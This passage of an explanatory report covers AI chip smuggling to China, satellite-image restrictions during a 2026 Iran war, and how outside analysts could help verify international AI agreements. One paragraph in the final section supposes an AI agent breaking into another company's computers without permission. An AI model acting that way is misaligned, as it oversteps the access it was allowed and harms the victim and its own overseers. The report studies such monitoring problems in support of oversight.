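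Reporters had identified Super Micro servers and some of their routes into China before prosecutors filed charges in the Super Micro case in March 2026. The Financial Times had reported that traders in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often shipped the servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen, and that the company's products were popular on China's black market in mid-2025. Prosecutors added the names of defendants in the indictment and described a company in Southeast Asia that was buying far more servers than it could store or use.

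Smugglers also allegedly fooled inspectors. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A recording from that December allegedly shows the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection.

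An open-source analyst who had obtained the August count would have wrongly placed nearly 17,000 chips in Southeast Asia, at eight chips per server. Bloomberg identified the Blackwell rack in Shanghai by its serial number, a method that fails if someone has moved the sticker to another machine.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

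In other cases, the smuggling method was public before the charges. In August 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a broker had moved 2,400 H100s worth $120 million to a company in eastern China. He helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, then rented data center space to hold the chips until any inspection was over. Its reporters learned this by interviewing smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors, and by reading procurement documents. Later indictments describe similar methods, including a Florida case in which the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal.

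### Missing chips at Megaspeed

Public records were most useful in the case of Megaspeed. Bloomberg used trade records to calculate that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspections had found servers and racks containing about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI uses the difference, 50,000 chips, as the upper limit on how many Megaspeed might have diverted.

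The gap also has innocent explanations. Servers can sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and some may have arrived after the inspections. But Megaspeed kept inspectors from checking everything. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then put the company on a no-sale list.

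US officials were investigating Megaspeed before Bloomberg published its figures. Their investigation began in 2024, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, according to Raj in *Explained*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so American firms need a license to sell to them and will usually be refused one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, or would become involved, in diverting chips. It did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.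 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, called the listing of its Singapore unit "erroneous".

### How allegations can overstate the flow

Smuggling allegations often cover more chips than anyone has shown to have reached China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. An analyst who added all 130 to a total would include 56 that may never have entered the country.

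The difference is much larger in the two biggest cases. The Super Micro indictment traces $510 million of servers to China, a fifth of the $2.5 billion in the scheme, although it also says that most of the servers ended up there. Nobody has publicly shown that any of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. An analyst who counted only the $510 million, left out Megaspeed and accepted the ten smaller cases would get about 59,000 H100e instead of 282,000.

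That strict total is almost certainly too low, because it counts only the smuggling that prosecutors and reporters have described in detail. But it is a better measure of how much smuggling the public evidence directly documents. The difference between 59,000 and 660,000 comes from judgments about disputed cases and undetected ones.

Sellers may also exaggerate their business to reporters, and the same chips can appear in two sources. Epoch AI could not tell how many of the chips in the 2025 Financial Times investigation had come from the Super Micro scheme, so it kept the two estimates separate.

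### Nvidia's response

For years Nvidia said there was no evidence of smuggling. Huang once argued that the company's Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly 1.8 metric tons and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. But the alleged smugglers shipped servers as ordinary freight through other countries, so the weight was no real obstacle. Nvidia also argued that illegal trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

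Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

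The admission shows that smuggling happens but not how much. Huang has an interest in a low figure, since evidence of large-scale smuggling could lead to tighter limits on Nvidia's sales. His claim about what the company believed could also be true however many chips were smuggled by customers it did not suspect.

Nvidia may soon have better data than anyone else. It has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. It had offered this software as an option while opposing a bill that would make location checks compulsory. By the time its CEO testified to a Senate committee, Nvidia had begun requiring customers to use software that tracks chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). If the software works and smugglers can't disable it, Nvidia could count at least some missing chips directly. Outside analysts would benefit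 only if the company or the government published the results.

### How rule changes alter the count

Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on its model, when it arrived and whether the exporter had a license. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China under the earlier rules, and by April 2025 China had lawfully imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The US government then required a license for the H20, so one that was legal to import in March would have counted as smuggled in May without a license. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports.

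The H20 ban also affected smuggling of other chips. During the ban, the most popular smuggled chip was apparently the B200, which is far more powerful and had never been legal to sell to China. Buyers who could no longer get H20s may have bought better chips on the black market instead. Epoch AI reports that black-market demand seemed to fall at first when the ban ended, but could not tell whether it recovered once China blocked the H20.

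By contrast, the US has loosened its export rules for the H200, a stronger relative of the H100. An H200 that arrived in China in mid-2025 was smuggled. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to China, and since the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department has issued licenses case by case. An analyst who learns that a Chinese data center has H200s today can't tell from that alone whether anyone broke the law.

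Legal sales may now be much larger than smuggling. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data reported by Head Topics. That is almost twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025 together. Approved chips may never ship, and the total combines chips of different computing power. But if most of them arrive, the smuggled share of China's computing capacity could fall well below a third even if smuggling continues at the same rate. The published estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover any change in smuggling since then.

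Future estimates should account for a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A smuggler who buys through a Malaysian front company now needs either a license or a parent company that passes as American before the first shipment.

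The same rule requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Epoch AI had left this remote use out of its estimate because it was generally legal. Some of it could now break the rules even if no chips enter China, and counting servers at the border would not reveal it.

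## Dependence on satellite companies, open records, donors and tips

Independent analysts own no satellites and cannot compel anyone to hand over records, so they depend on suppliers who can stop supplying them at any time. In March 2026, a week into the US-Israeli air war on Iran, the satellite company Planet began delaying its images of the Gulf. Within a month it had cut off recent images of most of the Middle East at the US government's request, without a formal order.

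### How Washington can limit images

American companies need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to photograph the Earth from space and sell the pictures. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a provision in these licenses called *shutter control*, which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. Because such an order would go to an image company rather than a newspaper, constitutional protections for the press would probably not stop it.

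The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution.

The US government loosened its other limits as foreign companies caught up. In 2006, according to O'Connor and Curlee, a company had to wait 24 hours before releasing an 82 cm resolution image to any user the government had not approved. New rules in 2020 put the fewest conditions on the least capable satellites and made most restrictions temporary. Under those rules, any restrictions were to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The remaining limits on resolution expired in 2023.

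The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign companies. For two decades the limit was a resolution of 2 m, too coarse to recognize most vehicles. The Commerce Department changed it to 40 cm in 2020, years after foreign companies began selling images sharper than 2 m.

The U.S. government can also cut off access to images it has paid for. In March 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid to Ukraine, the government suspended Ukraine's access to an unclassified online platform that provided commercial satellite images. Ukraine itself had announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies in May 2024 to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared Russia could use them.

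### The Iran war

In the first days of the war, commercial images contradicted officials on several subjects. On March 2 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said he had no indication that anyone had hit a nuclear site. But images from the American company Vantor, formerly Maxar, showed that strikes had destroyed three buildings at Natanz: two staff entrances and the cover over the only vehicle ramp to the underground halls. In The Express Tribune's *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026), David Albright suggests that Grossi probably relied on earlier images.

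Other pictures showed damage to American bases that the Pentagon had not yet described. Reporters also used satellite images and video to show that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, where Iran says 175 people died. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes later press reports that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible.

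Planet then restricted its images in several steps.

| Date, 2026 | What Planet did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Delayed new images by 4 days | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| March 9–11 | Extended the delay to 14 days | The same area, all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| April 4 | Withheld images indefinitely, going back to about March 9 | Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region |
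| By early July | Reopened about 250,000 images | Iran, including nearly 800 military sites |

The July release left limits in place for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

In March a Planet spokesperson said the delay was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. But in April the company told customers that the US government had asked all image providers to withhold pictures voluntarily. Vantor, which had also tightened its controls, said it had received no explicit request. Planet may have described the request too broadly, or Vantor may have used a narrow definition of "request". The Pentagon declined to comment, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover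 Iran War*.

Planet had good commercial reasons to agree. Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of Planet's revenue in the latest quarter came from defense and intelligence contracts. Because the companies acted voluntarily, the government apparently never had to show that it had limited the restrictions to the smallest area and the shortest period. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space policy, said in Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* that no company seemed to have blocked images of such a large region before.

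The limits on satellite images outlasted the heaviest fighting. In October 2026, the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had recently shrunk. Those zones had included some places in Europe and North America. But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a New York Times report that restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Some images were evidently available, because the article included a Planet image of a Saudi airport from September 18.

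Congress may make such limits more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate image companies, especially government contractors. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

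Planet's hold covered the Gulf states, so the restrictions also affected the monitoring of AI data centers. In April 2026, an analyst tracking construction at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would have needed another supplier of sharp images.

### What analysts used instead

Suppliers outside the United States filled part of the gap. Investigators bought sharp images from Airbus in France and found others through resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia. They used free images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites to study destroyed towns in southern Lebanon and tankers near Iran's main oil terminal. Bellingcat released a tool that searches for damaged buildings in radar data from Sentinel-1, one of the Copernicus satellites.

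None of these replaced Planet's near-daily coverage of nearly all land. Logan Williams of Bellingcat told CJR that his team had used it to find new stories and to follow ships smuggling grain. Lewis and Eveleth had also relied on it to map the silos at Yumen.

Free images might have been enough to find those silos. At 10 m resolution, each dome would cover about 41 pixels and show up as a pale patch in the desert, but analysts would have had trouble showing what the domes were for.

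Chinese images are another possible substitute, but in May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms that it said had supplied satellite images to Iran. One of them, MizarVision, had also published pictures of American military activity. American researchers would now probably break the law by paying those firms.

A hold on satellite images can delay evidence without destroying it. Planet kept photographing Iran during its hold, so when it reopened access in July, the BBC could go back through almost four months of images and assess the damage. At least 60 facilities at one air base in Isfahan province appeared heavily damaged, according to Israel National News. A four-month delay is tolerable for tracking a two-year construction project if the company eventually releases everything, but in an investigation into a missile strike, the images may arrive too late to affect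 what officials admit.

Satellite companies can also restrict how analysts use images they already have. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists temporarily took down several pictures of China's silos because Maxar did not allow anyone to overlay its images on a competitor's. Overlays show whether a feature in one company's image appears in the same place in another's. Analysts could still put the images side by side, but readers would have had to match the features themselves.

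### When records close

Governments can withdraw documents as well. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended some foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a Chinese financial data company, stopped showing many foreign clients details of who owned Chinese firms. In May of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that studies of Chinese data published by American think tanks had helped prompt the restrictions.

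Those changes made it harder to trace a company's owners the way C4ADS had traced Sun Sidong's, but some records remained available. The Middlebury team still had purchasing documents for its Leshan investigation in 2024, and Bloomberg still had investment approvals and tenders for its 2025 report on data centers in Xinjiang. Researchers can keep using notices they saved before a website went offline, but they cannot recover notices they had not yet found.

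Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in April 2022, two months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Analysts turned to the figures of Russia's trading partners and to shipment records that commercial data firms continued to sell. They could still estimate how much Russia was importing, but they could no longer compare its partners' figures with Russia's own, as mirror statistics require. Buyers also have to take private vendors' records more on trust, since they may not know how the vendor got them or what is missing.

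American cargo records have gaps too. The United States makes ships' manifests available, but an importer can ask customs officials to keep its name and its suppliers' names confidential for two years, and can renew the request. Aircraft manifests are not public. This matters for tracking AI hardware because air freight would be a small part of the price of an expensive server. The 27 servers in one of the Earthmade orders, for example, cost about $280,000 each.

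### Who pays, and who supplies the leads

Donors can end a line of research by withdrawing funding, even if they don't dispute its findings. Four foundations (MacArthur, New Land, Ploughshares and Prospect Hill) paid for the Federation of American Scientists' 2021 study of China's silos. MacArthur, one of the field's largest donors, had already decided that year to stop making grants on nuclear issues.

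Analysts can lose government funding too. In 2025 the State Department ended its funding for work by Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which had used satellite images and other public material to trace Ukrainian children taken to Russia. The closure of Middlebury's degree programs will also leave fewer places to train new analysts.

Public money also pays for free images. According to CJR, the Trump administration has withdrawn funding from the next mission in NASA's Landsat series and told NASA to study handing the work to companies. Researchers warn that this could expose Landsat to the same pressures Planet faces. A nonprofit called Common Space wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups from a country outside US control, but it still needs to find a country and funding.

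Foundations, customers and governments can influence which subjects analysts study by paying for the work. When a foundation funds research on Chinese missiles, analysts produce more of it. SemiAnalysis sells its model of the data center industry, so it has good reason to study what its clients want to know. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the number of reports on a country or company partly depends on who was willing to pay for them.

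Satellite image companies influence what gets covered through the images they release. Early in the war, Vantor gave the press pictures of the region that mostly showed damage to Iranian sites. It told reporters that it would not delay images of the Middle East for journalists in its news program, but that it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. A newsroom that relied on Vantor could therefore document damage to Iran's bases much more easily than damage to America's. Michigan Public reports that by mid-March both Vantor and Planet had stopped distributing images to the press.

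Tips from exile groups and governments raise a similar problem. They can be wrong, as when the Iranian opposition group that was right about Natanz was wrong about Lavizan-3. Even an accurate tip leads analysts to the site the source wants exposed, and verifying it doesn't reveal any sites the source left out.

### Checking images from a government at war

In 2026, Washington Post reporters examined satellite pictures that Iran had published as evidence of more than 100 successful strikes on facilities of the United States and its partners. Iran had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and the reporters had no recent Planet images to compare with the pictures.

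The reporters laid Iran's pictures over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get, to check that buildings and roads matched. They then compared lower-resolution Copernicus images from before and after the strikes to see whether the same spots had changed. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine. In total, the reporters found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

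Copernicus could confirm large changes but few details. A building 20 m wide is only two pixels across in its sharpest optical images, so a small fake crater added to a roof might have gone unnoticed. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said recent Planet images would have given his team full confidence.

In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged structures that Iran's pictures did not show. If the total includes those ten, the other 207 came from pictures that Iran chose to publish. The Post's count is therefore good evidence that Iran hit many targets, but it cannot show how often it missed.

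Investigators have used similar methods to expose false satellite evidence. In 2014 Russia's Defense Ministry published satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers around the time Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine. Bellingcat compared patches of vegetation in the images with commercial images of the same places and concluded that the ministry's images were taken weeks earlier than it claimed. Bellingcat also claimed that the images had been digitally edited, but this claim was weaker because forensic specialists criticized the software test behind it.

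This kind of check also works on AI-generated pictures if analysts have a trustworthy image from about the same date. Jeffrey Lewis told Michigan Public that it is much harder to separate fact from fiction without recent satellite images. A company that withholds its images to keep them from an enemy also makes it easier for that enemy to spread forgeries.

### Deciding when to publish

Planet's stated reason for the limits was serious. Iran was firing missiles and drones at bases where Americans and their allies were living, and a recent image might show an attacker where aircraft were parked or whether the last strike had missed. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. Iran had its own satellite images, and several news organizations reported that it also received images from China and targeting data from Russia.

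Sam Lair of the James Martin Center argued that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that an indefinite hold was harder to justify. He is largely right about aircraft and troops, which move. His argument is weaker for a radar station, because Iran could still learn from a two-week-old picture that it needed to attack again. But that is a better reason to withhold pictures of particular bases than to block most of a region. O'Connor and Curlee had recommended in 2024 that the government consider controls for specific locations.

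Delays in getting images also hinder investigations. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because governments are still disputing what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said that without recent images his group has to qualify its findings more carefully.

Analysts of silos and data centers rarely face such urgency. The public would have lost very little if Lewis and Eveleth had waited two weeks to announce the silos at Yumen. The harder decision for these analysts is how much detail to publish. Exact coordinates let other people find mistakes, as Kristensen's did for the supposed missile base near Kunming, but the owner also learns from them which features gave the site away. Thompson described North Korea's traders setting up new front companies after each exposure, so publishing a company's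 name can also leave an analyst unable to follow it.

The best-known written guidance is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020. It advises investigators to be open about their methods and to consider how they could harm witnesses, victims and other people. It is mainly for human rights and criminal investigations, where the people at risk are often identifiable. It is less useful to someone who has found a missile base and must guess whether an attacker already knows about it.

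An analyst in that position can delay publication, blur a picture or leave out a detail that would help an attacker more than a reader. A sensible test is whether the other side could easily get the same information. Anyone can buy an image of a silo field for a few hundred dollars, so hiding its location protects almost nobody. Withholding the name of a person who explained what happens inside offers more protection, because the other side couldn't learn it from a satellite image.

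## What outside analysts could add to state intelligence on AI programs

Governments with their own spy satellites have often seen a secret site before outside analysts publish pictures of it. Outside analysts can still contribute, because those governments may not disclose what they have seen, and other countries may not believe them if they do. AI programs are harder for both governments and outside analysts to assess, because satellite images can't show what a computer is being used for.

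### What governments already knew

The best evidence that governments knew about a site first is for Natanz. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis quotes a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs in the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had suspected for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant there, partly because of reconnaissance images and purchasing records. About six months before the article, the United States had given the IAEA the site's exact coordinates, and the IAEA had asked a few of its staff to study commercial satellite photographs. The Iranian opposition group held its press conference later, in August.

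The date of the American briefing is uncertain. Hibbs's account points to June 2002, while the Carnegie Endowment puts it nearly three months before the press conference, which would be May. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, confirmed Hibbs's timing to the Associated Press. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to the opposition group, though he gives no direct evidence. A leak would explain why the group knew about the site but got its purpose wrong.

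The group later cited as support John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, who had said that Iran made its enrichment work public only after its opponents revealed it. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, rejected the claim. Negroponte was describing how the public found out, so American officials could still have known earlier.

Most of the evidence on whether governments already knew about North Korea's missile bases comes from what officials said after CSIS published its findings. South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that it already knew about Sakkanmol and was watching the other bases, according to The Korea Times. The Washington Times (2018) reported that President Trump tweeted, "We fully know about the sites being discussed, nothing new".

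Reporters disagreed about what South Korea's presidential spokesman had said about the North Korean missile bases. *Secret missile sites?* (Lee, 2018) quotes him as saying that intelligence agencies had watched them "in a much more detailed way using military satellites". *Hidden North Korean missile sites are 'nothing new,' South Korea says* (Kim and Smith, 2018) reports that he suggested almost the opposite, that the researchers had more detail than either the South Korean or the US government. Lee's version is more convincing because it includes the full quotation. Both governments were negotiating with Kim Jong Un and had reason to say they already knew about the bases. Still, a South Korean official had named one of them, Sangnam-ni, to reporters in 1999, so that claim was at least partly true.

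American officials have said less about when they learned of China's silo fields. In its annual reports on the Chinese military for 2018, 2019 and 2020, the Pentagon wrote that China appeared to be considering silos for its DF-41 missile, according to Lewis and Eveleth. *Beijing Blockbuster! Pentagon’s 2020 Report Underscores PLA Progress Toward Parity* (Erickson, 2020) notes that the 2020 report also mentioned a new silo at a training range and cited "commercial imagery from 2019". Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists had found that silo at Jilantai the year before, but the Pentagon did not credit them, according to the federation's *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report* (2020). The Pentagon may have learned about the silo from outsiders, or it may have cited a public image to avoid revealing a secret one.

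The Pentagon's 2020 report used data through late 2019, and work at Yumen began the following March, so the report could not have covered the silo fields. It projected that China's stockpile of warheads, then in the low 200s, would at least double within a decade. The Pentagon's 2021 report confirmed at least three silo fields and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to CBS News (2021). All three fields were public by then, so the 2021 report doesn't show when the Pentagon first knew about them.

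Strategic Command's reaction on Twitter in 2021 also leaves open whether the government already knew about these fields. The Washington Examiner's *Why isn’t the government telling us about Chinese nuclear weapons?* quotes the command's claim that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along". The command was referring to a growing threat, which it had warned about, and did not say it had known about these particular fields. American satellites very probably photographed more than 100 domes in the desert before outsiders did, but this is an inference from what the satellites can do.

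### What publication changed

Even if governments knew about all these sites, outsiders made the findings public and let other people check them. In August 2021, Admiral Charles Richard, who led Strategic Command, encouraged people who enjoyed looking at satellite images of China to continue, saying "I usually have to pay someone to do that," according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. The Pentagon had published no images of the silos, although it had released pictures of Russian-supplied fighter jets in Libya the year before.

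The silo images seem to have persuaded some critics who had doubted the Pentagon's forecasts of Chinese nuclear growth. They also helped the Pentagon argue for expensive new American nuclear weapons, so it had a reason to welcome them. In 2018, Trump dismissed press coverage of North Korea's bases as "Fake News" while he was trying to arrange another meeting with Kim. In both cases officials claimed to have known about the sites already, but they welcomed only the finding that supported their policy.

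Publication can also limit what leaders can do. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) argues that they now have less political and strategic freedom in handling such news. A president who learns of a silo field in a secret briefing can raise it privately with Beijing, but once newspapers report it, Congress and allies will expect a public response.

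Publicity probably helped inspectors at Natanz. The Carnegie Endowment notes that several governments had briefed the IAEA since the early 1990s about possible secret nuclear work in Iran, but inspectors could not verify anything unless Iran let them in. The 2002 revelations set off one of the most intensive inspection efforts in the agency's history. It is hard to say how much publicity contributed, because the agency already had the site's coordinates and was trying to arrange a visit.

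According to Lewis, Corey Hinderstein was the first to publicly identify Natanz as a gas centrifuge plant. Her institute had used confidential sources as well as the satellite image, and American officials had already reached the same conclusion, so the discovery may not have been independent. But she and Albright published an image and an argument that others could examine, which the American government had not done.

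### How the IAEA uses open sources

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the IAEA uses to assess a state's nuclear program. The state submits reports, inspectors collect their own data, and the agency gathers anything else it considers relevant, including public information and information that other states volunteer. Analysts compare the streams and draw conclusions about each state roughly once a year.

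The agency built a database of open-source material called the Open Source Information System (OSIS). Twice a day, its software searches the web for keywords related to nuclear technology and collects items such as news reports, government documents, scientific articles and social media posts. It tags each item by country and facility, and an AI model ranks the items by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for their assigned countries, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

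Collecting the material is easier than judging it. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) describe an overwhelming amount of information in many languages, with widely varying reliability. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* explains that the agency routinely uses commercial satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities. Information volunteered by states or organizations is a very small part of what the agency has. Its staff validate this information, compare it with other evidence and, if necessary, raise it with the state concerned.

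These precautions also help the agency defend its conclusions. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization has objected that relying on unverified open sources or outside tips contradicts the principle of objectivity. The complaint is self-serving, but the agency's experts did once think a Syrian textile mill resembled a centrifuge plant.

The IAEA can check public information against a state's declaration. If analysts find a large building near a nuclear site, they can see whether the state declared it and request an explanation. Nobody collects comparable declarations about AI programs. An outside analyst can check a data center against a permit, a company announcement or an export license, but the owner may have no duty to report how it uses the computers.

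### What an AI program exposes

Outside analysts can learn a fair amount about the equipment of an AI program but very little about how its owner uses it.

| Question | Where outsiders can look | What they can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data center here? | Satellite images, permits, press reports | Yes or no, once they have a lead |
| How much power can it use? | Cooling equipment, permits, utility records | A rough figure, if they identify the equipment correctly |
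| Which chips are inside? | Purchase records, company statements, court files | Often only a likely model and number |
| Is it training a model or serving users? | Company statements, insiders | Little without help from someone inside |
| Who is renting the chips? | Contracts, loan filings, leaks | Sometimes a name, rarely a full list |

The same chips can train a new model one month and answer users' questions the next. Suppose governments agreed to ban training runs as large as Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Each building at Stargate Abilene has the computing capacity of about 125,000 H100s and could complete such a run in about two months if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. An analyst who had measured a building perfectly still would not know whether anyone had used it to break the ban.

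A much smaller site could also break the ban. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 2.5 × 10²² operations a year, so a developer could break the ban in a year with the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s. With the chips Epoch AI assumes at Abilene, the site would need only about 16 MW of IT power, well below the size at which data centers are easy to recognize from above. Governments could catch more of these violations by counting chips, since even a site this small requires a large chip purchase.

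Better measurements of power would help only partly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments could measure the electricity reaching a site, or get grid data through espionage, and use the energy total to estimate the number of computing operations. The estimate would combine training with other work, and they expect that detecting smaller violations or unauthorized training may take more precise monitoring. They also think that even inspectors inside a data center would probably need chips that log their activity to detect a banned training run.

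It is even harder to tell from outside whether an AI system is acting without permission. If an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, broke into another company's computers, the victim might find the intrusion in its network logs, and the developer might have a record of the agent's commands. A satellite image taken that day would show the same building and fans as the day before. Outside analysts could study the incident only after the victim, the developer or an insider released some of the evidence.

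### What verification proposals ask of outsiders

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to verify an agreement on AI and sort them by how much cooperation each would need. They class satellite images, customs data, energy monitoring, financial records and whistleblowers as national technical means, a broader use of the term than in Cold War treaties. Governments could use these methods without permission from the country they were watching. Inspections would need that country's consent, and using a chip's own hardware to track it would need rules for chipmakers.

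In the proposal, governments would use customs records to look for a surge in AI chip imports too large for a region's declared data centers. Outsiders can do something similar with commercial trade data, as Bloomberg did for Megaspeed. But the comparison works only if somebody has declared how many chips the data centers hold, and customs data would not show chips a country made itself.

Wasil and colleagues also consider how a country might cheat. It could put a data center underground, hide it at a power plant or spread the computers over several small sites. It could also conceal the cooling by pumping heat into a large body of water. A data center releasing 100 MW of heat would warm a river flowing at 5 cubic meters a second by almost 5°C, which a thermal sensor might detect, but it would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second by only about 0.24°C. The IAEA noticed North Korea's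 new reactor partly because its cooling water had melted river ice, but a country hiding a data center could choose a larger river.

Burying a data center would not necessarily hide it, because the builder would still have to dig a large hole, as Iran did at Natanz. Small sites in existing buildings look like a better way to cheat.

Whistleblowers could reveal what satellite images cannot show, such as what a company is training. Wasil and colleagues propose offering them legal protection, secure reporting channels and payment for verified information. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Three people shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. However, a determined government could stop its engineers from contacting anyone.

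Later proposals depend even more on access. Krawec cites a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for approaches such as tamper-proof chips, human inspectors and cryptographic signatures that show whether data is authentic. Independent researchers could help design and test these methods, but they would need permission from whoever controls the data center to use them there.

Krawec describes a clearer role for outside analysts. She examined 24 IAEA tools and asked whether each could have an equivalent for AI. She rated a public version of OSIS as highly feasible because an independent group could build it without a treaty or anyone's consent. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, leaks and shipping information, tagged by country, company, model and hardware. She rated AI companies' voluntary reports, for example on incidents and misuse, as moderately feasible.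 She gave a low rating to inventories of all the hardware in each data center because they would require an authority with the power to demand them.

She rated each tool by how easy it would be to set up, and the easiest one would reveal the least about what happens inside a data center. A public database might hold a hundred articles about one building without showing how many chips it contains, though a single honest inventory would give the number. The database would also need to record where each claim first appeared. Otherwise, ten articles repeating one rumor could look like ten sources, as happened with the lists of North Korean missile bases.

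Ulrich and colleagues separate the roles of outsiders and governments more strictly. They define *monitoring* as gathering information relevant to an agreement and *verification* as judging whether a state has complied, and they argue that only the parties to an agreement can judge compliance. Under these definitions, an outside group could report that a data center seems to exceed a limit, and governments would decide whether that was a breach and what to do about it.

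### Should outsiders have a larger role?

A government can share outside analysis more freely than its own intelligence. Ulrich and colleagues point out that it can show allies, and even adversaries, work that contains no classified data. This was one attraction of a 2018 partnership between CSIS and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the US government.

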